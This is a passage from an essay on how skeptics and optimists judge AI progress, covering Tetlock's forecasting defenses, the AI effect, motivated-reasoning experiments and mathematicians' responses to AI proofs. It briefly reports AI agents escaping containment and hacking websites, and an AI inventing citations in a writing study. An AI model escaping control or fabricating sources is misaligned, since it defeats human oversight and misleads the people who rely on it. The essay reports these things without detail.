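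In the worked example, a person who believes that companies always cheat stays at 64%, but that belief can't explain a test that outsiders run. If the person needs a separate 20% excuse for that result, they drop to 26%. An excuse about one company also does little to explain results from another. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson accepted the proof because it had a Lean certificate and because outside experts had understood it and written their own exposition. A person can extend the suspicion of cheating from OpenAI to the whole industry, but a conspiracy among competitors is less likely than misconduct at one of them.

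### Tetlock's defenses

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and studied how they reacted when their forecasts failed. For some events, he also asked them beforehand how likely each outcome would be if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. From their answers, he could calculate how much each expert should change their mind once the outcome was known. Those who had been wrong typically changed their minds much less than their own answers required, and they defended their original view in a handful of ways, all of which both sides of the argument about AI can use.

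| Defense | A skeptic's version | An optimist's version |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions for my forecast never held | I meant a machine with no human help | I assumed that companies could get enough chips |
| Something from outside interfered | Nobody expected so much spending on computing | Regulators slowed everything down |
| It almost happened | Progress very nearly stalled | The model was one step from a full solution |
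| I was wrong only on timing | AI will hit a wall, but later | It will happen, but in two more years |
| Nobody can predict such things | Technology is unpredictable | Technology is unpredictable |
| It was the right mistake to make | Better to doubt hype than to fall for it | Better to prepare too early than too late |
| Unlikely things sometimes happen | The machine got lucky | The test was unlucky |

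Any of these defenses may be true. In 1995 Quebec voted to stay in Canada by about one percentage point, so an expert who had forecast its departure was nearly right. But Tetlock's experts used the defenses selectively. Those whose forecasts had failed were much more likely to use them than those whose forecasts had come true, who seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong. A skeptic who thinks a machine got lucky with one proof should therefore consider whether it could have been unlucky with the problems it failed to solve.

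Lakatos's test also applies to these defenses. "Wrong only on timing" is a respectable revision if the forecaster gives a new date and a reason for the delay. Without a date, no result can count against it. A forecaster who postpones the date every two years is explaining every failure with the same excuse, just like the skeptic who says that companies always cheat.

Optimists have a similar excuse, which is that the tester used the wrong model. It is often true, because many people judge AI by old or free systems. Someone might be 90% sure that AI can do a task, and think that if it can, a test has a 50% chance of failing because the tester used the wrong model and cannot fail for any other reason. A report of failure should then lower their confidence only to 82%. If the same excuse explains every later report, their confidence will stay at 82%. But the excuse implies that the best current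 model will succeed, so anyone with access to that model can check.

One optimistic excuse, about the game of Go, has done badly. A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that amateurs had learned to beat Go programs that are stronger than any human. Aaronson first answered by asking how the top human players were doing against the top programs. Later he asked whether anyone had tried to fix the weakness, and said that if people had tried hard and failed, there might be a deep limitation. According to another commenter's history of the research, people had tried, and nine rounds of retraining had still left KataGo open to attack, although with a large amount of search it lost only about 4% of the games in which it was attacked, down from about 80%. A Go player added that the people who knew most about the problem still thought real robustness seemed out of reach. Aaronson said he would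 await further results. Treating the weakness as a glitch was reasonable at first, but it implied that a fix would be fairly easy, and it has not been.

One of the oddest excuses in the thread came from a man who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. He wrote that he had never expected to live to see computers become competent programmers. He had changed his mind a little, and now thought AI might improve itself slowly enough for people to influence the process. But he found his own survival so improbable that he had also begun to wonder whether he was living in a simulation, or in one of the few parallel universes where AI had not yet killed him. The parallel-universe explanation will fit however long he lives.

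## Why solved tasks stop counting as intelligence

A person can accept that a machine did a hard task without help and still conclude that the task never needed intelligence. This is an example of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Some people who do this are protecting a belief, while others have learned something about the task.

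### From Turing to Deep Blue

The pattern is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Alan Turing (1950) described people who would grant that machines could do everything he had mentioned but insist that no machine would ever do some other thing, such as have a sense of humour, learn from experience, use words properly, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. He noted that people seldom gave any support for these claims. He thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one purpose, and had very little memory.

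Turing also expected that success wouldn't impress these people. If told how a machine could do X, they would think the method "really rather base", since it had to be mechanical. He compared the search for the mind to peeling an onion. We strip off each operation we can explain mechanically to find the real mind underneath, but the last skin may have nothing in it.

By about 1970, computer scientists had turned the pattern into a saying. In *CV*, a page that lists his adages, Larry Tesler gives his wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". People usually misquote him as saying that *artificial* intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. But Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore have to find another name for anything a machine or an animal can do. The misquotation is closer to a 1970 remark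 that Wikipedia's *AI effect* attributes to Bertram Raphael, that AI is a name for the problems we can't yet solve properly by computer.

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described both patterns. Other fields absorbed the AI programs that worked, which left AI researchers with only the "failures". That can happen without anyone feeling threatened. But she also wrote that whenever a computer was made to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said "That's not thinking" (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2016).

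Chess is the best-known example. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Events thoroughly disproved this prediction, as Davis notes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

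In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, who went on to win the match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, in a story that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon said Deep Blue was thinking, while the philosopher John Searle called it a hunk of junk. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what "the new arbitrary measure" of intelligence would be, and suggested playing Go or filling in a tax form without getting an audit.

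### Protecting a belief or learning about a task

The case for suspicion is that the standard for intelligence so often changes just after a machine meets it. In September 2026, Aaronson recalled that twenty years earlier, he and his most skeptical colleagues would have told people to panic only when AI agents were breaking out of containment and hacking websites, and when AIs were solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. By 2026, AI had done both. He described his position as the skeptical one of 2006, updated for what had happened since, and he suspected that people who said they would take AI seriously at the next milestone had no intention of doing so.

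He suggested imagining the news of the past few weeks sent back twenty years, and asking whether people then would have seen the start of an AI takeoff. He thought they obviously would. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard reports that a friend made the same argument about 1995. Béchard adds that GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, convincing people in typed conversation that it was human, and that this barely made the news.

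This test works well for catching people who have forgotten what they used to say, but it gives the wrong answer for chess. If someone had sent the news of Deep Blue back to 1979, Hofstadter would have concluded that IBM had built a machine that could talk about poetry. Davis points out that Deep Blue couldn't answer the question "What is checkmate?", or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. People in the past would have overestimated it because they had seen only humans play chess, and human abilities tend to go together.

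Hofstadter had a good reason to stop believing that championship chess requires general intelligence, because Deep Blue played at that level and plainly didn't have any. Anyone could check the basis for this explanation, which was not true of the claim that a company secretly had human help.

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that success on a narrow task need not be a step toward general intelligence, and that benchmark names encourage people to assume it is. A program that scores well on a "reading comprehension" test may have found statistical shortcuts in the questions, and may fail when the wording changes. Psychologists would say that the test lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is named for. In *The next Turing tests* (August 2026), Hernandez-Orallo, Collins and colleagues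 called for new ways to evaluate AI. They think the Turing test still has too much influence on how people picture progress, although researchers stopped using it as a formal benchmark years ago, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026).

The failures of machines have also taught researchers that some tasks they thought were easy, such as seeing and walking, are hard. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at checkers and intelligence tests fairly easily, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. The wish to protect human pride does not easily explain, on its own, why people would conclude that chess is easier than it looks and that crossing a room is harder.

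However, a task can lose its status for bad reasons too. The AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed that Deep Blue wasn't really intelligent, because it could win a game but couldn't recognize a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. He rejected the more popular argument that it showed no intelligence at all because it only searched "blindly" through moves. Any real explanation of intelligence, he replied, will break it down into small steps that aren't themselves intelligent, and a single neuron isn't clever either. Hofstadter had said that a machine can play chess without deep thought just as one can fly without flapping wings. McDermott used the same comparison for the opposite conclusion: to deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies. They agreed about what Deep Blue could do. (McDermott had himself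 told his students in 1996 that it would be many years before a computer could challenge the best players.)

An experiment by the psychologists Santoro and Monin provides some evidence that news about AI changes people's standards. According to Stanford GSB, around 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think AI lacks, such as personality, morality and relationships. But they did not give lower ratings to logic or language, which people think AI shares, so the results match only half of what the AI effect predicts. Participants may also have taken "essential to being human" to mean whatever sets humans apart from the machines they had just read about, which would be sensible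 rather than defensive. The data predate ChatGPT, and the question was about humanity, not about what machines can do.

Whether it is reasonable to revise a standard depends a lot on the original claim. Hofstadter cared about chess mainly as a sign of something else, so he could learn that it was an unreliable sign. But someone who said that no machine would ever beat the world champion was wrong, whatever chess turns out to require.

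### Two questions to ask

People may change their standard for intelligence because they have learned something or because they want to protect themselves. To tell which, it helps to ask whether they stated the new standard before a machine met the old one, and whether a machine that met the new standard would change their minds.

Hofstadter does well on both. In 1979 he ranked chess with composing music and writing literature, so the other two were already on his list when he dropped chess in 1996. He also said he would feel it was "a terrible thing" if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level, which suggests that such a computer would change his opinion.

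Searle's standard also predated Deep Blue, since he had already written a book against the possibility of mechanical thought. But he required consciousness, and no chess move could have shown him that a machine was conscious. This isn't a fault in his philosophy, though it means nobody could use his view to predict which tasks machines would or wouldn't be able to do.

While Kasparov was still ahead of Deep Blue, Davis argued that Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and finding the machine's weaknesses. He added that even if a later program overcame this, a reasoner who can think abstractly would still have far greater creative powers than one who can't. Davis thus told readers before Kasparov lost that a defeat at chess wouldn't change his mind on this point, which is much better than saying so only afterward.

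The people in Aaronson's complaint fail both questions, but he doesn't name them, and he is guessing that they don't mean to keep their promise to reconsider. The test works only on someone who has made a definite claim, and its result isn't final. A person may honestly notice an important distinction only when a machine exposes it, as Hofstadter did with chess and thought. But a standard that someone invents after the event deserves less trust until it has survived a result or two.

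Optimists can also move the standard for intelligence, usually by lowering it. In 1996, Kasparov's adviser Frederick Friedel said he could "smell" the beginnings of intelligence in Deep Blue, although it couldn't explain what checkmate was. The modern equivalent is to announce artificial general intelligence (AGI) too early. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology last until OpenAI reaches it. Béchard reports that under an October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts must verify any such announcement. The panel will still have to decide what "most economically valuable work" means, ideally before it has an announcement to verify.

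### The Olympiad gold medals of 2025

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that forecasters had been betting on for years. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called it a "moon landing moment". The mathematician Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University replied skeptically the following month in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

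Some of her objections were about the test. AI models often write several solutions and submit the one they judge best, which she compared to letting a group of students work separately and then hand in their best answer. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said that the organizers couldn't validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used or whether people had helped. Five models available to the public, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, had done far worse in a parallel contest, where none produced a single completely correct solution.

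Her main objection was that contest problems are unlike research problems, which can take nine years instead of nine hours. She quoted Kevin Buzzard, who said that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an Olympiad gold medal, he was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there. In her own field, every model she asked had made the same subtle mistake about a topic at the edge of current knowledge.

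Mathematicians seem to have held this standard before a machine met the old one. They knew from their own careers that a person can have one of the two skills without the other. Buzzard had only one of them at eighteen, and Riehl became a tenured professor after failing to make the US Olympiad team.

Riehl also said she would be happy to have an AI solve her mathematical problems if a proof assistant such as Lean could verify the results, but she thought that "we aren't quite there, yet". She would never trust a language model's proof that she couldn't verify herself because, she said, such a model only predicts the next piece of text. This is close to the reasoning Turing described, that the method is too base to produce the result. But it led her to ask for a check on the result, which an AI can pass whatever its method.

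AI met the research half of this standard in May 2026 with the unit distance disproof. It met both halves in September, about thirteen months after Riehl's article, with the Navier–Stokes solution and its Lean proof. Anyone who adopted her standard in 2025 therefore had to accept by autumn 2026 that AI could do research mathematics. Buzzard did accept it, and was one of the seven specialists who called AI remarkably good at proving theorems.

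The objection about multiple attempts has held up less well. It was fair for a contest against schoolchildren, but in research, failed drafts only make a proof take more work. They don't make people think less of the theorem.

AI's success in contests can be a useful warning that research-level ability is coming, even though contests are a poor substitute for research. Mathematicians who were right about that difference could therefore still have learned too little from the medals. Suppose someone in June 2025 gave a 10% chance that AI would do research-level mathematics within two years. Suppose they also thought AI had a 60% chance of winning a gold medal that summer if it was on course for research-level mathematics, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The medal should then have raised their estimate from 10% to 25%. Riehl did write that the models' reasoning was "improving rather dramatically",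 but she began her next paragraph by saying that she still wasn't worried.

### Mathematics as understanding

Since AI started proving major theorems, many mathematicians have said that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal, human understanding. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, describes this sentiment as "echoing throughout the mathematics community". He published the piece ten days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh (2026) noticed that declarations and open letters about protecting mathematical research had become much more intense after the same announcement. The timing makes the reaction look like a textbook case of the AI effect.

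But the idea is much older than the announcement, and mathematicians expressed it before they had machines to compete with. *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), by the topologist and Fields medalist Bill Thurston, opens by suggesting that to ask what mathematicians accomplish is really to ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics. In 2007 Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, wrote an essay on the many ways mathematics can be good, as Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2024) recalls.

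The mathematician David Bessis had also made the argument before, in his book *Mathematica*, which distinguishes "official math", the formal system of axioms and theorems, from "secret math", the human intuition that creates it and makes it usable. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), a month before the unit distance result, he illustrated this with his own work. He considers one of his best theorems shockingly easy to prove, and says the hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He never submitted the paper containing it to a journal. He made his name instead by using one of the paper's definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and he calls the David who settled it a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

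Bessis's story is also evidence that mathematicians cared a lot about theorems. He says the profession gave no credit for definitions, looked down on explanation and gave the best jobs to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He quotes the English number theorist G. H. Hardy: "Exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds." Sanderson agrees that outsiders "can be forgiven" for thinking that mathematicians mainly produce proofs, given what mathematicians celebrate. He mentions that Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing a book of explanations, and that Gowers said a Fields Medal makes people feel freer to do such work.

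Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, gives an example of how mathematicians used to respond when a famous problem was solved. After Daniel Gorenstein announced the classification of finite simple groups in 1983, most turned their attention elsewhere, although questions remained, including why the largest of the exceptional groups, the Monster, exists at all. Calegari thinks they were wrong to leave, and that solving the central problems of number theory would no more finish the subject than the periodic table finished chemistry. Mathematicians had also named unsolved problems when they had to explain what their work was for. Calegari quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who found that OpenAI's October release touched every major open problem he had ever mentioned in a talk, an article or a grant proposal.

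Some leading mathematicians have long believed that mathematics aims at understanding, but the effort to run the profession by that belief is mostly new. Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that the field needed to start asking about its goals and values, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). Sanderson wants universities to give academic credit for what he calls motivated explanations, in which the reader can see where each idea came from. A mathematician who ranked colleagues by their theorems for thirty years and then discovered Thurston in September 2026 has changed standards, unlike those who were already reading Thurston in the 1990s.

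Most of these writers don't deny what AI can do. Calegari calls AI "undeniably capable" of groundbreaking contributions across many areas. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, which GPT-6 Astra helped him to draft, the computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026) writes that the systems he has used are "already producing beautiful new ideas", and that everyone in the field is about to learn what it feels like to be unable to keep up. He still argues for more human mathematicians. If an AI designed a fusion power plant on principles no one had conceived of, he would want communities of people to understand why it was safe before anyone built it. A proof of safety wouldn't be enough, because a theorem holds only within a model and someone has to judge whether the model fits the real plant. Sahai accepts that one could leave that judgement to AI too, and calls this "a serious position",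 but he rejects it because he thinks people should understand the reasons for decisions that shape their world. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, also questions priorities rather than AI's ability when he objects to an "excessive emphasis" on having AI solve open problems.

Statements about what people value in mathematics sometimes include predictions about what AI will be able to do. In October 2026 the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences released a paper on the future of the field, and Tao (2026) quotes its summary in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*. The Academy lists developing mathematical understanding, identifying promising questions and providing key ideas among the human contributions that "will remain essential". If the goal is for people to understand mathematics, people will have to do the understanding. Whether they will also have to provide the key ideas is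 a factual question, which Thurston's essay does not help to settle. Sahai had reported a month before the Academy's paper that AI was already providing some of them.

The view that mathematics is for human understanding doesn't guarantee mathematicians a role either, because AI might become better than they are at explaining things. Sanderson says there will never be an equivalent of the proof checker Lean for motivated explanations, since readers have to judge them. But readers could compare explanations of the same theorem without knowing which ones an AI had written. If they learned more from the AI's explanations, anyone who cared about understanding would have to count that as a success. AI already does some of this work. GPT-6 Astra helped Dana Moshkovitz make sense of the Unique Games proof.

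## Identity, livelihood, politics and audience

Dana Moshkovitz had a personal reason to hope that the Unique Games proof was wrong. Aaronson recalled that on the night OpenAI released it, her nine-year-old son taunted her that a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career. She complained about the writing, then worked to understand the proof. She also had a reason to hope it was right, because she had always believed the conjecture while many colleagues doubted it.

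Many people have something to gain or lose from what AI can do, and some may judge the evidence by whether they want its conclusion to be true. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Skeptics and enthusiasts often accuse each other of it.

### "Can I believe it?" and "Must I believe it?"

In *How We Know What Isn't So* (1991), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich described motivated reasoning as people asking whether they can believe a conclusion they like, but whether they must believe one they dislike. Most claims have some evidence in their favor and most evidence has some flaw, so people can usually get the answer they want to either question.

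In her 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Ziva Kunda explained that people don't simply believe whatever they like because they want to feel objective. They need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, so they search their memory for supporting facts and give up the conclusion if they can't find enough. In one of her experiments, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article linking caffeine to a disease that affects women. Among men, who had nothing to fear from the disease, caffeine consumption made no such difference.

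People also examine bad news for longer than good news. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave people a strip of ordinary paper and told them it tested their saliva for an enzyme. The strip never changed color. People told that an unchanged strip meant poor health waited longer for a result, and repeated the test more often, than people told that it meant good health.

A person can become biased in this way even if all their criticisms are fair. Suppose a reader who dislikes AI sees ten reports of AI successes and ten of AI failures, and four of each are flawed. She checks only the successes and correctly discards the four flawed ones. She is left with six successes and ten failures, although the sound evidence is six of each. An enthusiast who checks only the failures will be left with ten successes and six failures.

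### The classic experiments and their replications

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of them in favor of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it didn't. The studies used different methods: one compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighboring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so that neither conclusion always came from the better study.

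The students rated how convincing the studies were on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that found deterrence 1.4 and the other −1.8, while opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters said they favored capital punishment more, and opponents said they opposed it more.

Someone with good grounds for a belief can reasonably give a lower rating to a study that contradicts it, because that study is more likely to be flawed than one that agrees. Lord and colleagues accepted this, but they objected that the students had graded the studies by their beliefs and then used the grades to strengthen those same beliefs.

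Later experiments have supported the biased grading of evidence much better than the polarization. The two sides moved apart far less when researchers measured their attitudes before and after they saw the evidence, instead of asking them how much they had changed. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, and found that people on both sides moved a little toward the evidence they saw. If AI is similar, showing skeptics a good result will seldom make them more skeptical, even if they criticize it.

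People can also keep a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. In 1975 Ross, Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones. They told some students they had got 24 out of 25 right, and others that they had got only 10. The researchers then explained that they had chosen the scores in advance. Students given the high score still rated their own ability at the task higher than students given the low score rated theirs.

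The students with low scores kept believing something unflattering, so wishful thinking can't explain the whole effect. A better explanation is that people think of reasons for a result when they hear it, and still have those reasons after they learn the result was false. Someone who read that mathematicians had to sift the unit distance proof out of the model's output might have thought of reasons why a language model would need such help, and might still believe the story after Daniel Litt said it was false. Fuller corrections seem to work better. In 2007 Cathy McFarland and colleagues found that the effect shrank greatly when experimenters also told people that the test itself was worthless.

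Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that people are often protecting their place in a group as well as a conclusion they like. He called this identity-protective cognition. For example, one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but it can make them lose their friends.

In an experiment first released in 2013, he and his colleagues showed 1,111 Americans a set of invented figures. Some participants were told that the figures came from a trial of a skin cream. Among people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. That means 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of everyone else, though the cream can look effective because 223 is the largest number. Participants who were good with numbers were more likely to interpret the results correctly. Other participants saw the same figures presented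 as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. In that version, skill with numbers helped mainly when the right answer suited the participant's politics, so the most numerate people disagreed the most.

Kahan's experiment is poor evidence that expert skeptics of AI are rationalizing, though its result is popular because it suggests that clever people are the best at fooling themselves. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand looked for the same effect in a large representative sample of Americans and found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. It is also hard to tell motivated reasoning from ordinary reasoning in such experiments, because liberals and conservatives already had different beliefs about guns and different friends.

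### People whose work is at risk

Workers whose jobs are most exposed to automation appear to underrate machines the most, as we would expect if people did so to protect their livelihoods. For *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) surveyed 3,012 German workers in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. They asked what share of the core tasks in each person's occupation a computer could do, and compared the answers with estimates from Germany's federal employment research institute. The answers were below the institute's estimates for 67.5% of workers and above them for 21.4%. In the more exposed occupations, the median answer was 30% and the median estimate was 75%. In the less exposed ones, the medians were 20% and 25%.

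But this pattern looks much more like ignorance than denial. People who knew very little about the subject would also produce it. Workers in exposed and safer jobs gave similar low answers, which happened to be about right for the safer jobs. The exposed workers were also less confident in their answers. When they learned the experts' figure, their estimated chance of retraining within two years rose by about five percentage points.

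The same is mostly true of a later experiment with tax advisers. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) surveyed 1,736 of them in Germany between November 2024 and April 2025. The experts thought computers could do 62% of a tax adviser's core tasks, and 97.7% of respondents gave a lower figure. After seeing the experts' estimates for four occupations, respondents raised their own by an average of 9.1 percentage points for tax advisers, 9.3 for auditors and 13.1 for tax clerks. The increase was almost the same for auditors, a job very few respondents did, as for their own occupation.

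They had also underrated how much of their clerks' work computers could do. A wish to protect their income doesn't explain this, because most of them were self-employed and the new information made them expect higher profits. But the advisers gave new information the least weight when it concerned their own occupation, so self-protection may still play some part. Both surveys covered computers in general, not only AI, and used the experts' estimates as the correct answers.

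Workers whose jobs are exposed to AI evidently don't all respond by denying what it can do. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that 40% of white-collar workers surveyed thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years. Surveys like this don't identify workers who avoid feeling threatened by deciding that AI can't do much.

Feeling threatened may also have little effect on whether people plan to use AI. *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption* examined intention to use generative AI among psychology staff in Britain's National Health Service. Other factors, such as how useful staff found the technology, explained 78.3% of the variation in that intention. Adding threats to their professional identity raised this to 78.7%. According to the study, people may find AI useful and threatening at the same time.

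*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) offers the most direct evidence of motivated denial. It reports ten studies of people who see relations between humans and AI as zero-sum. These people felt that AI threatened human identity, and one way they responded was to deny its competence. The effect was stronger when AI was superior to people and weaker when the task was dangerous, which fits the idea that people are defending something they value. However, this is a conference abstract that gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is only weak evidence for now.

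People's opinions of AI are also associated with how they judge its work. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked 129 people to rate the reasoning in two unlabeled texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI. About nine in ten participants correctly guessed which was the AI's. Those who rated the AI's text lower said it was shallow and lacked evidence, while those who rated it higher praised its logic and the research it cited, although the AI had made up the citations. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's preconceptions shaped their ratings. But participants described their views on AI writing after rating the texts, so the texts may have shaped those views.

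### Political identity

Some people who worry about AI risk suspect that denial is most common in two political groups. They think some progressives dismiss the idea of very powerful AI because it distracts from their fight against corporate power and because talk of superintelligence reminds them of religion. They think some accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, see it only as a tool that empowers people and so deny that it could escape human control. They base this conjecture on conversations and comment threads, and they don't apply it to all progressives or accelerationists.

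There are counterexamples on the left. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of the progressive magazine *The Nation* to fear AI and regulate it aggressively. The deniers in his title are people who play down the danger. One article can't refute a claim about some progressives, but it shows that a person can be hostile to AI companies and still think their products are powerful. Opponents of the companies even have a motive to believe this, because the case for regulation is stronger if the products are powerful.

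Surveys on this question need to account for people who say things they don't quite believe. In 2015 John Bullock and colleagues reported that Democrats and Republicans gave much more similar answers to factual questions about politics when they could earn small sums for correct answers. Someone who writes online that AI is fake may likewise be showing support for a side. A better survey would describe a task, pay people for correctly predicting whether a current model can do it, and compare their answers by party, occupation and opinion of AI companies.

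### What audiences and employers reward

Commentators can benefit from sounding more certain than they are. Suppose a columnist thinks there is a 60% chance that AI progress will slow next year. Her forecast could be graded with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability she states and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. She can expect a score of 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.40 if she says 100%. But the certain version makes a better headline, and very few readers will work out her score. In Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, those most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues.

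Newsletter writers who criticize AI, such as Ed Zitron and Gary Marcus, have an incentive to keep their readers, and so do writers who regularly announce that AI has changed everything.

Opponents who all believe the same thing are also easier to write about. In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided opinion on AI into his own camp, which thinks it is "real and dangerous", and another, which thinks it is "fake and it sucks". Riley (2024) objected in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* that Newton had misdescribed both who the skeptics were and what they thought. Readers who accepted Newton's division could easily have assumed that any impressive result refuted every skeptic.

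People who believe in AI progress also have motives for their views, often stronger ones than skeptics have. Employees of AI companies may own shares whose value depends on what AI will be able to do. They also earn high salaries and enjoy the status of working on something that might transform the world. These are good reasons to discount, but not ignore, the high expectations of Anthropic's staff. People who warned years ago that AI would become dangerous also gain standing if it turns out to be powerful.

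People on every side now accuse others of being driven by money or other motives. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) described social media accounts that accuse people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. He replied that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the accusation for their own reasons, but conceded that well-funded groups were also spreading the warnings. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalog of arguments about AI risk, includes the claims that researchers deny the risks because they find them unsettling, and that prominent men in science feel threatened by AI because they are used to being the smartest people around. Even if both claims are true, they don't help anyone estimate the risk.

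### The dispute over the word "denial"

Louis Rosenberg, writing in VentureBeat in late 2025, attributed what he called "AI denial" to fear. He called denial the first stage of grief and described talk of an AI bubble as a "societal defense mechanism" against the prospect of humans losing "cognitive supremacy". He gave no evidence that fear made people skeptical.

In *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, published in Mind Matters, the lawyer Richard Stevens answered another version of Rosenberg's argument. He complained that Rosenberg had not named a single denier and had confused denialism (rejecting established facts) with denial (a way of coping with bad news). He called the label a case of "poisoning the well", because it prejudices readers against critics without answering them. Stevens noted that Rosenberg runs an AI company, but Stevens has a stake too. He is a fellow of a center at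 the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, and the center asks for donations to explain AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism".

Stevens is right about the main point. Rosenberg's diagnosis is also hard to challenge, because any objection can be treated as a symptom. C. S. Lewis coined "Bulverism" in the 1940s for explaining why an opponent is wrong before showing that he is wrong. But "denial" still has a proper use. Stevens would apply "denialism" to someone who claimed that AI systems never improve.

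A motive is a reason to give a person's word less weight. An executive who would announce a success whether or not there was one gives listeners no evidence either way, and neither does a critic who would call any result a fraud. Motives don't affect whether a Lean certificate is valid or whether a critic has found a real mistake.

A fairer way to look for bias, which people can also use on themselves, comes from a 1984 study in which Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the capital punishment experiment. Telling students to be as fair and unbiased as possible didn't help, but asking them whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result largely removed the bias. A mathematician who doubts a machine's Lean-checked proof could ask whether she would doubt a colleague's proof with the same certificate. An enthusiast who dismisses a benchmark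 after a model fails it could ask whether he would have dismissed it if the model had passed.

### The Association for Human Mathematics

Research mathematicians have one of the strongest motives to deny AI progress, because AI now does the work on which they built their careers and reputations. But most of their public objections have been about values. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* acknowledges that AI may already have opened a significant chapter in the history of mathematics. In September 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 Fields Medal winners protested against a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field, Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

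The Association for Human Mathematics takes a harder line. When it announced its founding that month, it said its main goal was to protect mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies" (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026). Its members publicly promise not to work with those companies or publish AI-generated texts. In October, its *Members* page listed 808 people, 532 of whom had also promised not to use AI in their research.

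The day after OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics responded with its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Terence Tao reposted on his blog. The association says that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done", calls the release "a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. These objections would be just as strong if every proof were correct.

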